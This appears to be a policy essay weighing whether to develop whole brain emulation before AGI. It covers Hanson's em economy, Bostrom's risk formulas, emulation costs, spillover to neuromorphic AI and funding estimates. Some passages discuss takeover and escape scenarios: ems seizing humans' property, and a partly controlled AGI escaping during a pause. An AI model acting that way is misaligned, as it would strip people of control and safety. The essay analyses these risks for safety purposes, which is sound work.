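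In *The Age of Em*, employers choose the most productive people and copy them in huge numbers. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says that most ems would be copies of a few hundred people, typically running at 1,000 times human speed. Copies called "spurs" do much of the work, each spending a few hours on a task and then ending or retiring. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something they had chosen not to remember rather than as a death. Ems that last longer work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day and relax in beautiful virtual worlds. After a career of up to a century, they retire to slower, cheaper hardware.

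Hanson expects the em economy to double in size about every month, partly because factories can already make many kinds of equipment quickly. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days, and even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also notes that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. A similar jump would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

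An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year. A living person with $1,000 in investments that kept pace would have about $4 million by then. This is why Hanson expects people to be comfortable retirees as a group. But someone with no investments and no job would have nothing, so he advises people to get assets or insurance beforehand.

### What critics say about Hanson's economy

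In Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objects to the growth forecast because factories also need land, minerals and planning permission, and even zoning could delay growth. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. He seems right to doubt a one-month doubling time, at least while people control the land and the law.

Caplan also thinks Hanson makes ems' lives sound too pleasant. Hanson argues that employers would rarely use pain, since they rarely use it now. Caplan replies that employers rarely use it now because free workers would quit. Slave labour systems used pain readily, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Hanson's best answer is that wages near the cost of hardware leave little profit in owning slaves. That may be true of ordinary slaves, but it wouldn't protect an em with rare knowledge, such as a stolen copy of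 an AI researcher.

The most important disagreement for AI safety is about what happens to living people. Hanson compares them with today's retirees, whom nobody robs and kills, partly because doing so would undermine the laws and banks everyone relies on. Caplan replies that ems live through thousands of years in one human year, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing people's property, the chance that it happens within a human year is about 40%.

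That result requires about 100 generations in a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with a new generation every 25 subjective years, there would be only 40, and the chance would fall to 18%. Caplan also treats the risk in each generation as independent, although ems who grew up with stable property laws might keep them for the same reasons their predecessors did. But even 18% a year would be an appalling risk, and retirees can't do much to reduce it.

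Caplan doesn't expect this to happen because he thinks employers would copy humble, obedient workaholics, who would pose no serious threat to people. He makes the same distinction in a later summary, Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, writing that people stay in charge if ems are psychologically like robots but are in danger if ems are like humans. This is awkward for anyone who wants emulation first on the grounds that emulations would be human. More human emulations are more likely to want things for themselves, but docile ones might help their owners build a dangerous AGI.

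Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic and predicts that clever uploads will find a way to take people's income. It adds that if uploads were crowded into a few cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill most of them. If uploads turned out not to be conscious, replacing people with them would also eliminate everything that makes life worth living.

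Hanson expects ems to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, and better prepared for disasters. Eth thinks these traits should all help with aligning AGI, but that fierce competition in this economy could lead companies to treat safety as a luxury. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two and says he doesn't know what would follow.

The scenario also depends on other AI being less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. That now looks very unlikely, because AI already does a lot of the research at a leading laboratory. Hanson's book is still useful as a warning about cheap copying, but it is a poor forecast of the conditions in which emulation will probably appear.

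### Bostrom's two transitions

If emulation comes first, the world has to survive two transitions, as Bostrom called them, first to emulation and then to AGI. If AGI comes first and goes well, the world faces only one dangerous transition, and the AGI could help make emulation safe.

Let a₁ be the risk of catastrophe if AGI comes first, e the risk from emulation, and a₂ the risk from AGI if it comes after emulation. The world survives both transitions with probability (1 − e)(1 − a₂), so emulation first is safer only if:

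a₂ < (a₁ − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose the risk is 20% for AGI alone and 5% for emulation. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it cuts the later AGI risk below about 15.8% (0.15/0.95). If emulated researchers cut that risk to 10%, the total risk is 14.5%, and emulation first is safer. If they cut it only to 18%, the total is 22.1%, and going straight to AGI is safer.

| Risk if AGI comes first | Later AGI risk must be below this if emulation carries a 1% risk | If emulation carries 5% | If emulation carries 10% |
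|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | Can't help |
| 20% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

These risk figures are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous should be more willing to try emulation first, because a small reduction in that danger would offset the extra risk from emulation. But at a 10% risk from AGI, emulated researchers would need to remove nearly half of that risk to make emulation first the safer order.

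Bostrom gave several reasons to expect the transition to AGI to be safer if emulation came first. Fast, numerous emulations would be closer to AGI in ability than living people are, so AGI would be less of a shock and easier to control. Emulation could also extend the lead of whichever group was ahead, giving it time to build AGI without a rival close behind. But he thought a slower transition to emulation would make it more likely that many groups would compete for power. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of both is unclear.

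Eth thinks emulation first is still safer. He argues that if a team of brilliant, carefully chosen emulations can't build a safe AGI, living people are even less likely to manage it. That is probably true, but emulation first is safer only if the emulated team's advantage outweighs the risk of creating the team.

The result also depends on how long emulations exist before AGI arrives. In a review of Bostrom's book, Bayesian Investor (2014) doubts that emulation is nearly as risky as AGI, and expects the gap between them to be too short for competition among emulations to change human nature much. A short gap would lower e, but would also give emulated researchers less time to lower a₂.

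The formula also leaves out the chance that trying to build emulations produces neuromorphic AI instead. Eth considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three, because it would be as messy as a brain but would not reliably have a person's compassion.

### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

Emulated researchers can reduce the risk only if someone can afford to run them. The memory estimates were about 34,000 H100s per person, or 9,400 newer chips, so 20,000 is a reasonable middle figure. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

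The same chips might run the emulation at up to five times human speed, which would bring the price down to $8,000 per hour of thought. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 times as much. If chip prices halved every two years, it would take almost 11 years for the emulation to cost the same as the professional. By then AI would be cheaper too, because it runs on the same chips.

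Running the detailed brain model much faster than five times human speed is difficult. The model updates 10,000 times for each second of the person's experience. At 1,000 times human speed, the computer would have a ten-millionth of a second for each update, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Tens of thousands of chips in a data centre can't exchange signals that quickly. Hanson assumes specialised hardware, which might be much more compact, but nobody has built it. A four-year lead gives each researcher 20 years of thinking time at five times human speed, compared with 4,000 years at 1,000 times.

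If a government spent $3.5 billion a year on ten emulations that never rested, they would do about as much thinking as 220 full-time workers. The same money would pay for nearly 8,800 living researchers at $200 an hour. Shulman's method could get nearly nonstop work from the emulations by replacing each tired copy with a rested one, but the replacement wouldn't remember what the tired one had just learned.

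AI would be an even stronger competitor. If a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. Since emulation will probably arrive after AGI, those copies would do most intellectual work at least as well as the emulation.

The best reply is that some jobs need a human whom people trust. A government might not want an AI to decide whether another AI is safe to release, because both could share the same hidden fault. If a person has to decide, that person might need to be an upload, because an AI could produce evidence faster than a living person could read it. At $8,000 an hour, a 1,000-hour review would cost $8 million. That is cheap for such a job, because cutting the risk of human extinction by just 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average.

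But a living reviewer could do the same 1,000 hours for $200,000, so the emulation's advantage is its speed on problems that one person has to think through from beginning to end. In a three-month pause, an emulation could do 15 months of connected thinking, which no number of living reviewers could fully replace.

Extra copies of the same person protect against mistakes less than extra people would. If three independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. Three identical copies would tend to miss the same things, so the chance could stay close to 10%. A project would do better to emulate several different people, but each would have to accept a destructive scan, and the project would have to trust all of their emulations.

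So a few emulations might be worth having as judges or overseers. But they seem much less likely to do most of the alignment research, and the argument for creating emulations before AGI usually depends on their doing so.

### What it costs to hold AGI back

Waiting for emulation would also lead to more deaths. About 62 million people die every year, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation could kill him, but the disease will kill him if he never has it, and he may gain by waiting only if the surgeons are getting better.

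Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is launched and doesn't kill them, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence now would then give people more years on average than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

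The more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years.

His model can also show how long people should be willing to wait for emulation. Suppose emulation carries a 5% risk and AGI follows soon after it. After a wait of D years, a share s = e^(−D/40) of today's people are still alive, and the average number of years per person is:

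40(1 − s) + 1,400 × s × 0.95 × (1 − a₂)

Launching AGI immediately gives 1,400 × (1 − a₁). Setting the two equal gives the longest wait that is worthwhile for people alive now.

| Risk if AGI comes now | Longest worthwhile wait if emulation cuts AGI risk to 10% | If emulation removes AGI risk completely |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 22 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 63 years | 67 years |

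Even if the first human emulation arrived on Maximilian Schons's optimistic date, the world would have to delay AGI by more than 20 years for emulation to come first. That is far too long for someone who puts the risk from AGI at 20%, even if emulated researchers could solve alignment completely. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, the 20-year delay is barely worthwhile, and Schons's longer delays are not. People who think AGI would almost certainly kill everyone should be willing to accept even the longer delays.

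These figures include only people alive today, as in Bostrom's paper. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, because a few decades matter little compared with the whole human future. They would decide mainly on whether emulation would bring the later AGI risk below the threshold. Other dangers, such as war, would still give them some reason to hurry.

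Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's forum discussion, a reader complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a complicated ethical question and doesn't give his overall view. The criticism is fair about how people may use the paper, but anyone arguing for delay has to count the people who would die in the meantime.

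### Whether preservation makes waiting easier

Bostrom finds that longer delays become acceptable if fewer people die in the meantime. Preserving the brains of people who die could also make longer delays more acceptable, if a later technology could revive or upload those people.

If AGI now carried a 20% risk and emulation would remove it completely, the longest worthwhile wait would be about seven years. If everyone who died were preserved and had a 6% chance of living again, that wait would grow by only about six months. A 50% chance would lengthen it to about 16 years. Preservation could change the answer, but only if it worked much better than anyone can now show.

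Preservation would also have to reach nearly everyone. Preserving 62 million people a year at $20,000 each, the lowest price Nectome has offered, would cost over $1.2 trillion. The price would fall at that scale, but most people die far from anyone who could preserve them well.

Bostrom points out that old and seriously ill people have the most reason to want AGI soon, because they are the least likely to live until it arrives. Brain preservation can reverse that preference by letting them wait. If storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, the risk of losing a brain over a 20-year delay is about 18%. The delay may be worth that risk if it makes AGI much safer, since a catastrophe would probably destroy stored brains along with everyone else.

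### Emulation between AGI and superintelligence

Governments could also develop AGI first but delay superintelligence until emulations could help. Salamon and Shulman raise the possibility of using a partly controlled AGI to create emulations, which would then work on more advanced AI.

This order would avoid most of the long wait. It also fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI and then pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to test. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

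Emulation might just fit into a pause of two or three years. At today's death rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year pause, though the AGI's medical discoveries might save some of them. Keeping the AGI safe during the pause would be harder than finishing emulation in time. An AI clever enough to work out the brain's learning rules in a few months might already be clever enough to escape. The shortest estimates for emulation also depend on help from superintelligence, which the pause is supposed to prevent.

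Competition is another obstacle. Bostrom estimates that the leading AI developer is currently only a few months ahead of its rivals, so no company could pause on its own for two years. Governments would need an agreement covering every developer close to AGI, with inspectors who could check that the largest data centres weren't training anything more powerful. If governments reached such an agreement, they should spend the first months testing the AGI itself, because that would reduce the danger soonest. They should start scanning people only if they expected the agreement to last long enough for the emulations to be tested and put to work.

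## Deciding whether to fund emulation research before AGI

A single foundation could double the world's spending on emulation research, which is probably tens of millions of dollars a year, without waiting for a treaty. A funder who thinks it would be safer to develop emulation before AGI might want to do that. But the research would also produce knowledge about the brain that AI developers could use, and they might build something dangerous with it long before anyone has emulated a person.

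### How partial results could backfire

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives the fullest version of this spillover argument:

1. To emulate a person, scientists have to learn to copy many different things, such as cell types, circuits and learning rules. Some are much harder to copy than others.
2. Scientists will therefore be able to copy some of them years before they can copy them all.
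3. AI developers can combine the parts that work with machine learning. They don't need the result to resemble anyone.
4. The missing parts may include whatever makes people care about each other. The result would be neuromorphic AI that learns as well as a brain but has no reliable compassion.

On this view, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects will stop before then. A laboratory might emulate a mouse as a safe trial. The mouse itself would be harmless, but another group could copy the method, make the simulated cortex many times larger and train it to do office work.

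In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI (Salamon 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*). After a later conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the main surprise at similar workshops was that everyone there wished uploads could come before AGI. They trusted accurate uploads, but they couldn't see how to get them without first producing neuromorphic AI with neither a human upbringing nor human emotions.

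At least one company, the start-up Flourish, is now developing brain-inspired AI models that use less power. It has raised $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). If the world spends $20 million a year on emulation, that sum would fund 25 years of it. Flourish could use a good result from an emulation laboratory much faster than the laboratory itself could.

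### Whether anyone can copy a brain without understanding it

The spillover argument would be much weaker if a laboratory could copy a brain without learning how it works, because AI developers would learn little from the copy. It would be an enormous file of neurons and connections that would behave like the person when run, but would break if anyone altered it.

Robin Hanson thinks engineers can copy a whole brain cell by cell if they can measure what each type of cell does to its signals. Brain cells evolved to process signals reliably, so he expects the parts that carry signals to be fairly isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Engineers have already relied on this isolation to make artificial ears and eyes.

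Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. One of his examples is a group of neurons that makes a nursing mother's milk flow by releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes. Their function is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to explain how they fire together, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. A 2008 model finally reproduced the pulses by having the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

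In another example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it. Some of its neurons seem to keep a chemical trace of the taste for three to eight hours. A scientist who tested those neurons for only a few seconds at a time would miss the trace, and an emulation built from the results would lack it.

Byrnes concludes that modellers need to know what a circuit is for, because otherwise they can't tell whether their model of it is good enough or what it is missing. People would therefore have to understand the brain before they could emulate it, and with that understanding they could also build new minds from its principles. They might give one a cortex ten times the normal size, or replace its ordinary drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes expects any period with uploads but no AI built this way to last a couple of years at most.

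His examples are good evidence that blind copying is hard, since the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to reproduce and still struggled. They are weaker evidence about the order in which dangerous knowledge will arrive. A scientist can work out the oxytocin pulses without discovering anything about how the cortex learns. But a full emulation of a person would require both, so a project that completed one would eventually have to acquire the dangerous knowledge of how the cortex learns.

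### Eth's three routes

Eth plots the safety of engineered AGI, neuromorphic AI and emulation against how closely each resembles a brain, and gets a J-shaped curve. Engineered AGI starts fairly low on safety. Adding features of the brain makes an AI messier and harder to align, so safety falls. A nearly complete copy of a brain would include human values, so safety rises above the level of engineered AGI. A research programme that stops halfway could leave the world with neuromorphic AI, the least safe of the three.

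Eth therefore supports speeding up emulation only if this makes emulation more likely to come first without also raising the chance that neuromorphic AI does. He thinks research on nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside a living brain, meets that condition. In his view, emulation needs these probes because much of the brain's computing happens inside cells, whereas neuromorphic AI may need only general principles of how the brain works.

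Better probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake engineered AGI. Eth replied that neuromorphic AI and emulation would probably arrive close together, so better probes could easily change which came first. He expected a wider gap between neuromorphic AI and engineered AGI, which better probes would be less likely to close.

That was a reasonable bet in 2017, but engineered AI is now so far ahead that it may produce AGI before either emulation or neuromorphic AI arrives. The probes also risk spillover, because they could show synapses changing while an animal learns, which is the kind of knowledge a company like Flourish would want. A funder who accepts Byrnes's reasoning should therefore prefer maps of dead brains.

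### Why the spillover might be small

Byrnes strongly supports mapping brains, though he thinks most projects that aim at emulation are probably harmful. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he argues that the wiring of the cortex mainly records what an animal has learned, while AI developers would want to know how it learns. Small studies have already looked closely at the circuits that repeat throughout the cortex, so a complete map would add little.

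He expects a map to reveal much more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks produce innate drives such as hunger and loneliness. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and by his estimate scientists carefully characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could help researchers choose which groups to study first to learn how a brain produces compassion, and AI designers might be able to use the findings.

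The essay leaves open whether maps of the brain's wiring would, alone, help AI developers, but it questions whether funders can tell a safe project from a dangerous one. People have often paid for AI safety research that made AI more capable. The warning is fair, but it applies to almost any technical work on AI safety, and a map of the hypothalamus looks like one of the safer projects to fund.

Another reply is that AI developers hardly use neuroscience. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Two drew on it heavily: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that made computers good at recognising images. Both are from before 1990. Five drew on it a little, and 13 did not draw on it at all, including the transformer design behind today's language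 models.

This record is better evidence about past spillover than about spillover from a successful emulation programme, because neuroscientists haven't yet worked out the brain's learning rules and so couldn't pass them on. The spillover could stay close to zero for years and then become large once researchers discovered those rules.

A commenter under the essay argued that leaks wouldn't matter because AI companies are making rapid progress without them. The author replied that there would be no point in emulating people unless they could do something important that AI can't, and that researchers would have to get that ability into a computer before they finished the emulation, so others could take it. This reply works well against anyone who hopes emulations will outthink AI, but less well against someone who wants a few emulated people as judges, because their value would come from other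 people's trust in them rather than from an unusual ability.

### When an attempt would raise the risk

Suppose ordinary AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and neuromorphic AI carries 30%. If emulation comes first, the total risk is 14.5%, including the risk from the AGI that follows it. Let q be the chance that an attempt at emulation ends in neuromorphic AI instead. The attempt leaves the risk unchanged when:

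0.30q + 0.145(1 − q) = 0.20

This gives q = 0.055/0.155, or about 35%. If the chance of ending in neuromorphic AI is higher than that, the attempt makes the world more dangerous, even though success would make it safer.

Extra funding would most likely change nothing, because ordinary AGI would still come first. The 35% limit applies only to cases where the funding changes which technology comes first. For example, a programme might raise the chance that emulation comes first by one percentage point and the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first by three. Neuromorphic AI would then account for 75% of the changed cases, and the total risk would rise from 20% to about 20.2%.

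| Risk from neuromorphic AI | Highest tolerable share of changed cases that end in neuromorphic AI |
|---|---|
| 22% | 73% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 15% |

These risk figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure the risk from neuromorphic AI. But emulation research produces partial results before complete ones, and a personal emulation has only a small chance of arriving before AGI. If funding changes the outcome, the result therefore seems more likely to be neuromorphic AI than emulation. General funding for emulation would then be a bad bet unless neuromorphic AI is hardly more dangerous than ordinary AI.

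### What $100 million would buy

According to the memo, another reason not to fund emulation for the sake of AI safety is that the money would achieve very little. The memo assumes that emulation will arrive after AGI, when AI would be better at most of the work. Emulated people could then matter only if governments had halted further AI development for long enough to create them.

The memo first estimates how much time the money would save. If AGI is five years away, it expects the field to spend $250 million by then. It guesses that all this work would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by only a month, because AGI could redo most of it quickly. A further $100 million would be about 30% of the total, so the memo credits it with saving 0.3 months, or nine days. If AGI is ten years away, the field's work would save two months, but the extra money would be only 15% of the total, so it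 would again save 0.3 months.

Nine days matter only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready. Let T be the number of months needed to create them, Δ the number of months saved, and h the chance per month that the moratorium collapses. The chance that it survives for T months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it then collapses within a short interval Δ is about hΔ. So the chance that the saving makes a difference is:

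V = hΔ e^(−hT)

A very stable moratorium makes V small because the emulations arrive in time anyway. A very unstable one also makes it small, since they arrive too late even with the extra money. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

Δ e^(−hT)(1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T and the maximum is Δ/(eT).

With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The memo reduces this to 0.3% because a real moratorium is unlikely to have the chance of collapsing that gives the maximum.

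It then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulated people would be useful for safety, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a moratorium, and a 10-percentage-point cut in existential risk if they arrive in time. This reduces existential risk by 0.0003 percentage points. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone, that reduction saves about 24,000 lives on average.

| Investment | Time saved | Reduction in risk (percentage points) | Cost per life saved, on average |
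|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 0.00015 | about $800 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.0003 | about $4,200 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.0005 | about $25,000 |

A larger grant achieves less per dollar because the field is too small to use the money quickly. According to the memo, $10 million might be worthwhile compared with other ways of reducing existential risk, but $1 billion clearly would not be.

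### Which inputs decide the result

The expected length of the moratorium matters less than one might think. If the memo's other numbers stay the same, varying this length changes the chance that nine days make a difference as follows.

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that saving 0.3 months matters |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 0.1% |

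The time needed to create emulations also has a modest effect. If creating them takes three years instead of one, the maximum falls from 0.9% to 0.3%.

The two 10% guesses matter far more. An optimist who gives emulated people a 50% chance of being useful and a moratorium a 30% chance of being possible would estimate a benefit 15 times as large, while a sceptic who says 5% and 2% would estimate one a tenth as large. Neuroscience cannot settle this disagreement, which is mostly about whether governments would cooperate and whether living people working with AI could do the same job.

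The estimate of the time saved could also be badly wrong. According to the memo, researchers can't make much progress on the learning rules before AGI, and these will probably be the slowest step afterwards. But if the million measurements priced at $100 million in the memo were enough, one grant could remove most of that step.

Suppose the grant has a 50% chance of cutting the wait from twelve months to six. Six months is too long for the short-interval formula, so the gain is the chance that the moratorium lasts six months minus the chance that it lasts twelve:

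e^(−6h) − e^(−12h)

This is at most 25%, so the grant would be worth up to 12.5%, about 14 times the memo's maximum. If the grant has only a 5% chance of success, it saves 0.3 months on average and is worth about as much as the memo says. A funder could learn which number is closer to the truth by paying for a few thousand measurements on one type of neuron and checking whether the resulting rules predict how other neurons of that type change. Unfortunately, this research also has the most obvious use in neuromorphic AI.

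### Adding the spillover to the memo's numbers

The memo estimates the spillover separately. Its average estimate is that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress, though its single most likely figure is zero. It also estimates that the $100 million grant equals about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.21% of a year, so the grant would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days.

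The memo calls this 0.8-day acceleration of AGI essentially negligible and leaves it out of the final calculation. But the grant's benefit is also tiny, at 0.0003 percentage points. In the earlier example from Bostrom's model, safety research reduces a 20% risk from AGI by a tenth each year, which is two percentage points a year, or about 0.0055 a day. Losing 0.8 days of that research would therefore add about 0.0044 percentage points of risk, roughly 15 times the benefit. Even the optimist's larger estimate of the benefit would only roughly offset this added risk. By the memo's own estimate of the benefit, the grant does more harm than good if it brings AGI forward by more than about 80 minutes.

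Nobody can predict the arrival of AGI to within 80 minutes, so a shift that small shouldn't stop anyone from funding a particular project with a clear purpose. The estimates do show that the benefit to AI safety is too small to justify emulation research in general. People who want AGI sooner because it might save lives would count the 0.8 days as an advantage, but they have little reason to fund emulation to make AGI safer.

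### Paying for the science and medicine

A funder can also support this research because it would help patients and neuroscience, in which case it hardly matters whether emulation comes before AGI. Schons argues in Asimov Press that a brain emulation would combine the realism of a living brain with the convenience of a computer model, which researchers can alter as they like. Bobby Kasthuri, a neuroscientist who hopes to map a whole human brain, told the University of Chicago's podcast *Big Brains* that such a map could help explain mental illness. *Digital people could make AI safer* says this research might lead to fast connections between brains and computers long before anyone emulates a person.

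These benefits don't require a working human emulation. Fly models already help scientists decide which neurons to study, and better methods of mapping synapses would be useful even if nobody ran the maps as software. The cost of a mouse connectome also seems reasonable for a resource that thousands of laboratories could use. If it takes five years and $100 million, it costs $20 million a year. The memo's figures for world spending on basic neuroscience range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year, depending on what counts, so the map would use between 0.5% and 4% of that spending.

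Emulation research can spill over into AI even when its purpose is medical, so a careful funder could start with wiring maps, studies of how a synapse's size relates to its strength, and better preservation of human brains, all of which reveal little about how the cortex learns. Grants to work out the cortex's learning rules need more caution. The funder should ask people who understand AI to review them before the work starts, because a review can't prevent spillover once the results are public.

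A funder interested in disease should put money into cheaper microscopes and automatic proofreading before paying for a single very expensive brain map. One map of a healthy mouse brain can't show what goes wrong in a disease, because researchers need a diseased brain to compare it with, and several of each to allow for ordinary differences between animals. Few medical funders will pay for that comparison if the first map costs $100 million and the next ten cost $50 million each, but many would if the later ones cost $1 million each.
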